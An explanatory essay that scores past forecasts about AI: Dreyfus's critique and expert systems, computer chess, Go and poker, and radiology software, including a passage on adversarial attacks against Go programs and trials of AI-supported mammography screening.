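Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four classes. He expected computers to do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks such as logic, and to make limited progress on complex formal ones such as chess. The fourth class covered riddles, translation between natural languages and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns. In his table of the kinds of program suited to each class, he listed "None" for this one. He wrote that progress there would have to wait for a different sort of computer. Until then, he recommended that people and digital computers work together.

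*What Computers Can't Do* (1972) extended the argument to book length and emphasized the body more. Dreyfus held that people know how to act in a situation partly because they have bodies and needs that make some things in it matter to them.

This is close to the idea of *tacit knowledge*, skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the best-known description of it in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how we do it. This is a serious problem for anyone building an expert system, because an interviewer can't write down a rule that the expert can't state.

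In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages in learning a skill:

- A *novice* follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a set speed.
- An *advanced beginner* also uses cues learned from experience, such as the sound of the engine.
- A *competent* performer picks a goal and a plan, which determine what to pay attention to.
- A *proficient* one sees at once what matters, but still has to think about what to do.
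- An *expert* usually just sees what to do.

On this account, people rely on rules while learning a skill and stop using them as they become expert. Experts who try to state their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, so a program built from interviews with them can become competent but never expert.

The stages may well describe how people learn, but they don't show that a program that follows rules must perform worse than a person who doesn't. MYCIN is a counterexample, at least for choosing drugs from a written summary. Tacit knowledge can also sometimes be put into words. With patience, interviewers eventually got the nurses to describe their cues, and van Melle reports that some of MYCIN's experts felt writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent.

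Dreyfus had an answer to such cases, but it weakens his position. In a footnote about programs that imitated investment bankers, he wrote that they showed only that this kind of work was simple and stereotyped enough to formalise. In his view, the intelligence had gone into discovering the rules and was still needed to apply them judiciously. If every success proves that the task never needed much intelligence, no program can count against the theory. His table of four classes is a fairer test, because he named the tasks in advance.

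### What happened to hand-written rules

MYCIN's rules covered very little outside their subject. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would probably have died of the disease. McCarthy assumed that any doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea.

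The builders came to similar conclusions about where their method worked. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends it for problems that have a fixed list of possible answers, a single snapshot of data and a limited vocabulary. Those conditions rule out most of what Dreyfus called non-formal. The retrospective also notes that MYCIN's rules had the same form whether they recorded a definition, a cause or a chance association, which made them harder to maintain. Within five years of the project's end, new antibiotics had made much of the program's advice outdated.

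XCON, the most successful commercial system, had a similar problem on a larger scale. The computer manufacturer DEC used it to turn customers' orders into complete specifications for its VAX computers, after failing to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen changes every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

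XCON supports Dreyfus less clearly than the cholera case does. Configuring a computer is a formal task, the kind he thought could be programmed, and any program that describes a company's products has to change when the products do. But his argument does help explain why XCON became so hard to change. Its builders had to write each rule as if it stood alone, although how a rule should be written often depended on other rules.

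The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and by the early 1990s many of the firms that sold such systems had closed or moved into other work. Cheaper general-purpose machines caused part of this, so the collapse alone is weak evidence about the limits of rules. But together with the maintenance record, it bears out the critics' view that writing down what experts say would not scale up to expertise in general.

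### Learning from examples

Dreyfus's wider conclusion, that digital computers could not do the non-formal tasks at all, was wrong. Armstrong and colleagues noted that by 2014 computers could translate most passages understandably and had beaten people at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show full of wordplay. Language models, which run on the same kind of hardware, can now do much more.

Dreyfus was wrong to conclude that someone must make every relevant fact definite before a computer can use it. He inferred this from the fact that a digital computer handles only discrete, definite pieces of information. The inference looks sound, but a program can learn from examples without anyone listing the relevant facts. Engineers can build a program that recognises a handwritten 7 without specifying what makes it a 7. They collect thousands of labelled digits, and a training procedure adjusts a large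 set of numerical weights until the program's answers match the labels.

The problem that words and context must each be understood through the other turned out to be manageable in a similar way. A language model starts with a rough numerical representation of each word and repeatedly adjusts it in light of other words in the passage, so it doesn't have to determine any one word's meaning before the others.

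Dreyfus had come close to seeing this. In his own table, he wrote that people learn non-formal tasks from clear examples. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer whose individual components would not perform simple, easily described functions. This fits an artificial neural network, a learning program made of many simple connected units, except that engineers run it as software on ordinary digital machines. Learning programs already existed at the time. Dreyfus discussed one, Samuel's checkers program, and Frank Rosenblatt had proposed an early neural network, the perceptron, in 1957. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts that Dreyfus considered simulating the brain's physical processes, but objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. Engineers didn't need the equations, because a network can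 learn useful connection weights without copying a brain.

The argument from tacit knowledge fails for the same reason. When experts can't state their rules, interviewing them works poorly, but a program can still be trained on their past decisions or, better, on how the cases turned out. Tacit knowledge remains an obstacle where nobody has recorded enough examples, or where the records leave out what the expert noticed.

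### How much credit Dreyfus deserves

Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's 1965 predictions "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus had no background in computing, yet he foresaw that the optimism of the day would fade and identified ambiguity and context as the reasons. Armstrong and colleagues mainly criticize him for pushing a good diagnosis to an extreme. They think computer scientists should at least have considered that his diagnosis might be right, and they quote the historian Daniel Crevier's view that a less aggressive paper might have led to improvements much sooner.

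Some computer scientists attacked Dreyfus in return. In his 1968 rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert accused him of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as evidence that none could. Papert was right about that, and this part of Dreyfus's case later failed. But Papert didn't show that anyone had such an algorithm in 1968, and nobody had a good one for the non-formal tasks for decades.

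In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus expected further progress on simple formal tasks and none on ordinary language, and that was roughly what happened over the next twenty years or so. A harsher view is that he deserves no credit because he was a constant pessimist. If three-quarters of the forecasts of the day were too optimistic, a critic who rejected every one of them would be right three times out of four without knowing anything about computers. This is a good reason not to be impressed by his doubts about Simon alone. It is less persuasive about the paper as a whole, because a constant pessimist would not have distinguished formal tasks from ordinary language. Dreyfus does lose credit for setting no date, since his claim about digital computers in general could then be disproved but never confirmed.

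Dreyfus later denied that he had ever called AI impossible, which is half right. The 1965 paper leaves room for intelligent machines, provided they aren't digital computers. He had moved further by 1988, when he and Stuart Dreyfus published an essay contrasting the school that built minds out of symbols with the one that modelled neurons and took learning as its paradigm. They sympathised with the second, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. Language models have neither, yet they handle ordinary language well enough to pass for people in short conversations. That doesn't prove that they generalise as people do, but it is much more than anyone would have expected from a machine without a body on the basis of Dreyfus's argument.

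## What happened to the claims about chess, Go and poker?

Games are a good way to test claims about machines, because the rules determine who won. Both Dreyfus and the researchers he criticised had also published claims about how well machines could play chess.

### Simon's forecast and Dreyfus's defeat

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, to a meeting of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan production and other business activities. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his four predictions for the next ten years. He predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer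 programs, or of statements about them. Simon admitted that he had few working examples. One program could find proofs in logic, another played fair checkers, and several could handle "the rudiments of chess".

By 1965 people were already reporting progress on the theorem. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for a proof that, according to the reviewer, the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the program had proved one of the first theorems in Euclid, about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, and that Pappus had published the same proof around AD 300.

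The chess prediction failed, since a computer first beat the champion in a match 30 years after the deadline. When the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to Simon for a citation, Simon nevertheless replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He had been right that a computer could become the strongest player, but anyone who had planned around his date would have been badly misled.

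Dreyfus's best-known remark about chess, from 1965, was that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". His best evidence was a 1960 game in which a ten-year-old novice beat Newell and Simon's program. In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter printed the game with his remark as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction (*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*).

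Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which is in the present tense. He also called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), so the game showed only that his remark had gone out of date. But in the argument around that remark, he also predicted that progress would be limited. He held that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, for instance by noticing an undefended rook, and only then counts out the possible moves. A computer could count, but he saw no way to program the zeroing in, and without it the number of positions to examine would explode. Papert complained that Dreyfus never said how much progress would prove him wrong, so he could always dismiss a program like Mac Hack as insignificant.

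### Levy's bet

David Levy did say what would prove him wrong. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy said a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that none would (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy was earning £895 a year at the time. Donald Michie, their host, took half the bet. Papert and another programmer joined the bet later, and Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250.

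In 1973 Levy went further, writing that he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. In a 1979 interview he said that ten years earlier he would have called a computer champion nonsense, but that he was now certain there would be one. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes both statements.

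Levy had won his bet in between. In Toronto in 1978 he beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program he had faced, by 3½ to 1½. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he explains that the program calculated every short sequence of captures and threats but nothing beyond a few moves, so he made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. He lost only one game, in which he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen. McCarthy paid up and wrote that he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy when he made the bet, and he was sorry that the real progress had come from programs that examined huge numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way.

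Levy won a second bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. In 1989 a newer machine, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0, as he had predicted it would.

Levy was right for the ten years he had bet on but wrong about the world champion. His forecast about the International Master title held because the world chess federation did not give titles to computers, however well they played, which was not the reason he had in mind.

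### When would the champion lose?

By the 1980s most specialists were arguing about when, rather than whether, a computer would beat the top human chess player. But the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether this would ever happen. In 1983 Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, became the first program to earn a US Master rating, according to Creative Computing (1984).

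*Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) discusses a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong chess players at the 1989 computer championship in Edmonton. The table combines some of the survey's answers with other forecasts of when a computer would defeat the world chess champion, which happened in 1997.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | When a computer would beat the champion |
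|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | By 1967 |
| 1982 | Monroe Newborn, chess programmer | Possibly by 1987 |
| 1982 | Dan and Kathe Spracklen, chess programmers | About 1997 |
| 1982 | Ken Thompson, Belle's designer | After 2002 |
| 1986 | Levy, extending a graph of programs' ratings | 1994 |
| 1989 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, later of the Deep Blue team | 1994 |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | About 2000 |
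| 1989 | Levy, in the same survey | 2014 |
| 1989 | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Never |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt, Cray Blitz's programmer | 2010–2020 |

Levy's graph was off by three years, and his own guess, made three years later, was off by seventeen. One case proves little, but this one resembles Meehl's findings about formulas and the people who use them. The survey's median was also close, so the experts as a group were much more accurate than the most quotable individuals.

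Hyatt had answered 2000 in the survey but became more pessimistic as he learned more. He was bothered by the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can defend. Such a pawn wins some games and is lost in others. A person can usually tell which will happen, but his program could not look far enough ahead, and giving the pawn a fixed bonus was wrong half the time.

### How Deep Blue won

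A traditional chess program combines search with evaluation. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's two replies lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to White, measured in pawns. After B, they lead to positions worth +1 and 0. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B. If it examines B first, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −5, without examining Black's other reply. Real programs search many moves deep and use an evaluation formula to score the positions where they stop.

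IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess using 480 special-purpose chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). The whole machine averaged about 200 million. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

Kasparov beat an early version of Deep Blue in February 1996 but lost to an improved one by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had expected him to win easily and thought him poorly prepared. The loss disproved the claim that no machine would ever beat the champion, though a one-point margin over six games doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Later matches removed the remaining doubt, and in 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

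Speed doesn't fully explain Deep Blue's improvement between 1996 and 1997. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata argue that chess knowledge mattered more. Deep Blue had to consider four or five continuations at each turn, so looking one turn further meant examining four or five times as many positions. Doubling its speed therefore let it look less than half a turn further ahead. Yet grandmasters noticed that it had begun to adapt its play to the kind of position, for example by valuing a bishop more highly with some pawn arrangements than with others.

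This knowledge was narrow. The computer scientist Ernest Davis remarked after the 1996 match that the program couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* discusses Douglas Hofstadter's guess, made in that book in 1979, that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Hofstadter did not say that computers would never beat everyone. Deep Blue showed that his guess was wrong. He had conceded much of the point in 1996, when he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

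The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the idea that Deep Blue and Kasparov played in wholly different ways. In an excerpt published by Boing Boing (2007), he described Kasparov's brain as a parallel search engine too, with excellent methods for ignoring unlikely moves. But those methods are much of what people meant by intuition, and Deep Blue needed them far less. Whether or not Dennett was right, it was a mistake to infer that a machine would have to master chess much as people do.

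### Go

Defenders of intuition could still point to Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves on each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written a good formula for evaluating a position. Dreyfus had put both games in the same class, but by 1991 one speaker at an AI conference was arguing that Go was the better test, according to *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991).

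Two months after Deep Blue's victory, *The New York Times* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player, as saying that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. It took about nineteen years. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, made a much better-informed guess of perhaps ten more years, which was still too long.

AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Lee had expected to win by that score or better. Silver and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, explain how they replaced the missing formula with neural networks:

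- They trained a *policy network* on about 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict the next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself.
- They used games of self-play to train a *value network*, which estimates from a position alone who is going to win.
- During a game, AlphaGo searched mainly the moves that the policy network favoured, and judged the resulting positions partly with the value network.

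The policy network did much of what Dreyfus had called zeroing in. It picked out a few promising moves before any counting began, and nobody had written rules for how to do this. AlphaGo also found moves that people would have overlooked. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that it estimated a person would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing, and the move turned out to be strong.

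DeepMind's next programs learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random play, trained against itself for three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, though it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. A learned evaluation can take the whole position into account, which Hyatt's fixed bonus for a passed pawn could not.

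Deep Blue showed that a machine could master chess with little intuition. AlphaGo and AlphaZero showed that a machine could also learn to judge positions quickly and accurately in ways that nobody could spell out as rules. Both cases refuted the premise that mastery requires human intuition. No game can test whether a machine experiences anything when it makes such judgments.

### Poker

In chess and Go both players see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards and can bet heavily on a bad hand. Many people regarded bluffing as a matter of psychology. Few of them stated this as a dated forecast, so their view is harder to score than the claims about chess.

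Part of bluffing is mathematical and doesn't depend on reading the opponent. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100 on the last round. Her opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a third of her bets are bluffs, he gains $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two-thirds of the time, so calling earns him nothing on average. If she bluffs more often, he can gain by always calling, and if she bluffs less often, by always folding.

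Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, found such frequencies by playing against itself. After each hand it worked out how much better each alternative would have done, and in later hands it chose the better ones more often. In two-player poker this process approaches a strategy that can't lose in the long run against any opponent. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against four specialists, one at a time. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets), a margin very unlikely to be due to luck over so many hands.

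That guarantee doesn't hold for games with more than two players, so six-player poker was a harder test in theory. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus (2019) played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, after a statistical correction for luck. The standard error was 2.5, so this result is less certain than Libratus's, though a second experiment also favoured Pluribus.

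The claim that machines could not bluff therefore failed for these forms of poker. The professionals played on screens, so the matches did not test whether a program could read an opponent's face, an ability it evidently did not need.

### The hole in Go programs

Davis thought Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game and work out where Deep Blue was weak. Levy had done something similar in 1978. Kasparov and Levy were playing programs that people could still beat in ordinary ways, whereas by the 2020s the best Go programs were far stronger than any person.

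To look for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, while KataGo itself stayed unchanged (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing good Go. It lured KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, though a moderately skilled person would have noticed the danger.

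People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The method also worked against other leading Go programs. This doesn't reverse the conclusion about Go, since a program had to find the weakness first and professionals still lose in normal play. But the earlier matches tested programs in positions that normally arise, and their strength there did not carry over to every position an opponent could create.

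Repairs have proved difficult. KataGo's developers added examples of the trap to its training, which helped against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: this one, nine rounds of training against successive attackers, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with new versions of the same encirclement.

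## Why are radiologists still needed when software can read images?

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which had recently become very good at recognising objects in photographs. According to The New Republic, Hinton thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he said it might take ten.

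### The prediction and the reply

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction, with deadlines of 2021 and 2026, was about how well software would read images, which was Hinton's own field. The advice assumed that hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists, which depended on many things outside his field. American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so someone who started in 2016 would have looked for a first job in about 2022. The advice was good only if demand had collapsed by then or was about to.

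In a 2025 email to Lohr, reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), Hinton wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, transcribed in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it "a bad prediction" but still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He also recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. That is stronger than his 2016 claim that software would read scans better than radiologists, because radiologists could keep reading scans for years after software surpassed them.

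Many radiologists replied that interpreting images would remain a doctor's job. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America made this case in a 2020 letter to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. They wrote that the value of human interpretation "cannot currently be replaced" and that software safe enough to work alone was "a long way off", according to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. This performance claim has no date, but the letter indicates that it would be refuted by software that was as safe as the doctors it replaced, could use a patient's context, and could notice problems nobody had asked about.

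Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, said that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't.

### Computer-aided mammography

Radiologists had worked with image-reading software before. In 1998 the FDA approved a computer-aided detection program for mammograms (breast X-rays). It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for the use of such programs in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using them on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

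*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2007) followed 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software. At those seven, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared (specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 such women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the facilities didn't detect significantly more cancers.

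Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 66 facilities in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, was 85.3% with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it. Among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was significantly lower when they used it.

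Vara, a Berlin company that sells newer mammography software, says the old programs failed because they produced many false positives. Only about five in 1,000 women at a screening have a cancer that radiologists can find, so nearly every mark the programs made on a mammogram was a false alarm, and radiologists learned little from it. These programs predated deep learning, so their failure doesn't count against Hinton's prediction. But it shows that a program can be approved and widely used across a country without helping patients, which is why the later randomised trials matter.

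### The Swedish trial

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the best test of the newer software. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI tested whether software could safely take over much of the second reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, software estimated the risk of cancer, used that estimate to send each mammogram to one or two radiologists, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography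 screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. But finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. If the software were letting dangerous cancers through,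 there would be more interval cancers.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, though the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if the results ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which they did. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is no worse at preventing interval cancers, but it doesn't establish whether it is better.

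Other studies have found less benefit for detection. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings and found that programmes with AI detected almost exactly as many cancers as double reading. Even so, detecting as many cancers with fewer readings would be a substantial gain.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial didn't test software on its own. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to doing so. The software and two radiologists assessed the same mammograms, and researchers compared what different combinations of them would have found. The software alone detected 98% as many cancers as the two radiologists, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Radiologists still met to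 decide which of the flagged women to call back. The study's senior author, Fredrik Strand, nevertheless told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads for screening mammography".

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, compared Google's software with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The software identified 54.1% of the women who had cancer or developed it in that time, and the radiologists identified 43.7%. Both figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to three years later. The software wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women, 5.7% compared with 4.8%.

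For screening mammograms, then, Hinton's prediction about reading has roughly come true within his ten years, though not within five.

### Beyond mammograms

Mammography suits software unusually well, because the radiologist is looking for one disease in a standard set of images. In 2025 Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Lohr that AI tools "for the most part look for one thing". A chest CT can show a lung nodule, a broken rib or a blocked artery. A hospital that wanted software to check for all three needed a separate program for each.

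That limitation is now weakening. In September 2026 researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and several hospitals published DAMO RADAR, a single model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. They trained it on CT scans paired with doctors' written reports, so nobody had to outline each tumour by hand. On scans from 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, and the three who beat it were all senior, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both the model and the radiologists judged the scans alone, but a radiologist at work would also know the patient's symptoms, medical history and laboratory results.

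Progress on brain scans has been similar. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million imaging studies from routine care. It can answer questions about a scan and compare it with earlier ones. Neuro-VL diagnosed abnormalities better than the leading general-purpose models, which lacked access to private hospital images, but this doesn't establish that it is better than radiologists.

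General-purpose models have improved quickly from a low base. In September 2025 a group at Ashoka University in India published *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a set of 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 30%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro later reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

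The group then built a harder version with 200 cases, in which models also had to rate their confidence and could decline to answer. The Decoder reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, the best of 16 models scored 758, and many models gave wrong findings with full confidence. A radiologist can plan around a tool's uncertainty if the tool reports it, but otherwise has to check every finding.

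Hinton had said "radiologists" without limiting his claim to those who read mammograms. Judged by that broader claim, software was ahead of experts in some important tasks at his ten-year deadline but still behind them on difficult cases from across the field.

### Scans that no doctor reads

Regulators have begun to let software finish some cases by itself. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting the result. In Europe, the company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale there, for software that reports chest X-rays autonomously. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* defines autonomous reporting as producing the final report without any involvement from a doctor.

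In September 2026 Vara received the first such certificate for breast screening. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and Vara's software may now report the ones it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. A second program monitors changes in equipment, recall rates and cancer detection, and returns a site to full human reading if any change exceeds set limits.

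The evidence behind the certificate is indirect. In the company's main study, PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists who used its software found 17.6% more cancers. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that those radiologists also read the mammograms and chose when to use the software. PRAIM was therefore not randomised, and it did not test the mode that Vara can now sell, in which the software clears mammograms alone. Whether anyone uses that mode will depend on each country's screening guidelines.

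American regulators have moved more slowly on software that drafts complete reports. By June 2026 the FDA had given two programs that draft chest X-ray reports "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with the agency, but it had authorised none for sale (Palmer, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, 2026). One of the two, Aidoc's First Read, was still investigational at the end of November (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

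Reports drafted by software are harder to evaluate than a program that looks for one disease, which needs only one test of accuracy, because a draft could mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a size and a comparison with the last scan. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has assessed more than ten of the models that draft reports, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

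In 2020, the professional societies claimed that software able to work without a doctor was "a long way off". That has held so far for complete reports on most kinds of scan. But about six years later, a European regulatory body accepted that software can handle clearly normal mammograms without a doctor.

### What radiologists did with AI's predictions

A common argument for keeping a radiologist beside the software is that the two make different mistakes. In a hypothetical example Langlotz gives in Knowable Magazine, an AI tool detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90%. The radiologists still help, because they will spot some of the 5% that the tool misses. If the tool's misses and the radiologists' misses were completely unrelated, the two together would find 99.5%.

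But a radiologist who uses an AI tool has to know when to trust its predictions. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with the image alone and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, or both. The AI system saw only the image, but its predictions were more accurate than those of most of the radiologists.

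The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although someone who combined the information correctly would have become much more accurate. Confident predictions tended to improve accuracy, while uncertain ones tended to reduce it.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who used probability theory to combine all the evidence. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had already seen.

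A numerical example shows the second error. Suppose that half of the patients sent for a certain X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist looks at one image and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI system says 70%. If these estimates rested on separate evidence, the correct combined estimate would be about 78%. But both came from the same image, and perhaps from the same faint shadow. If so, the AI's estimate largely repeats what the radiologist already knew, and 78% is too high.

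Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could learn to avoid these errors, it would usually be better to give each case to either the software or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist using the software. Vara's certificate allows a similar arrangement.

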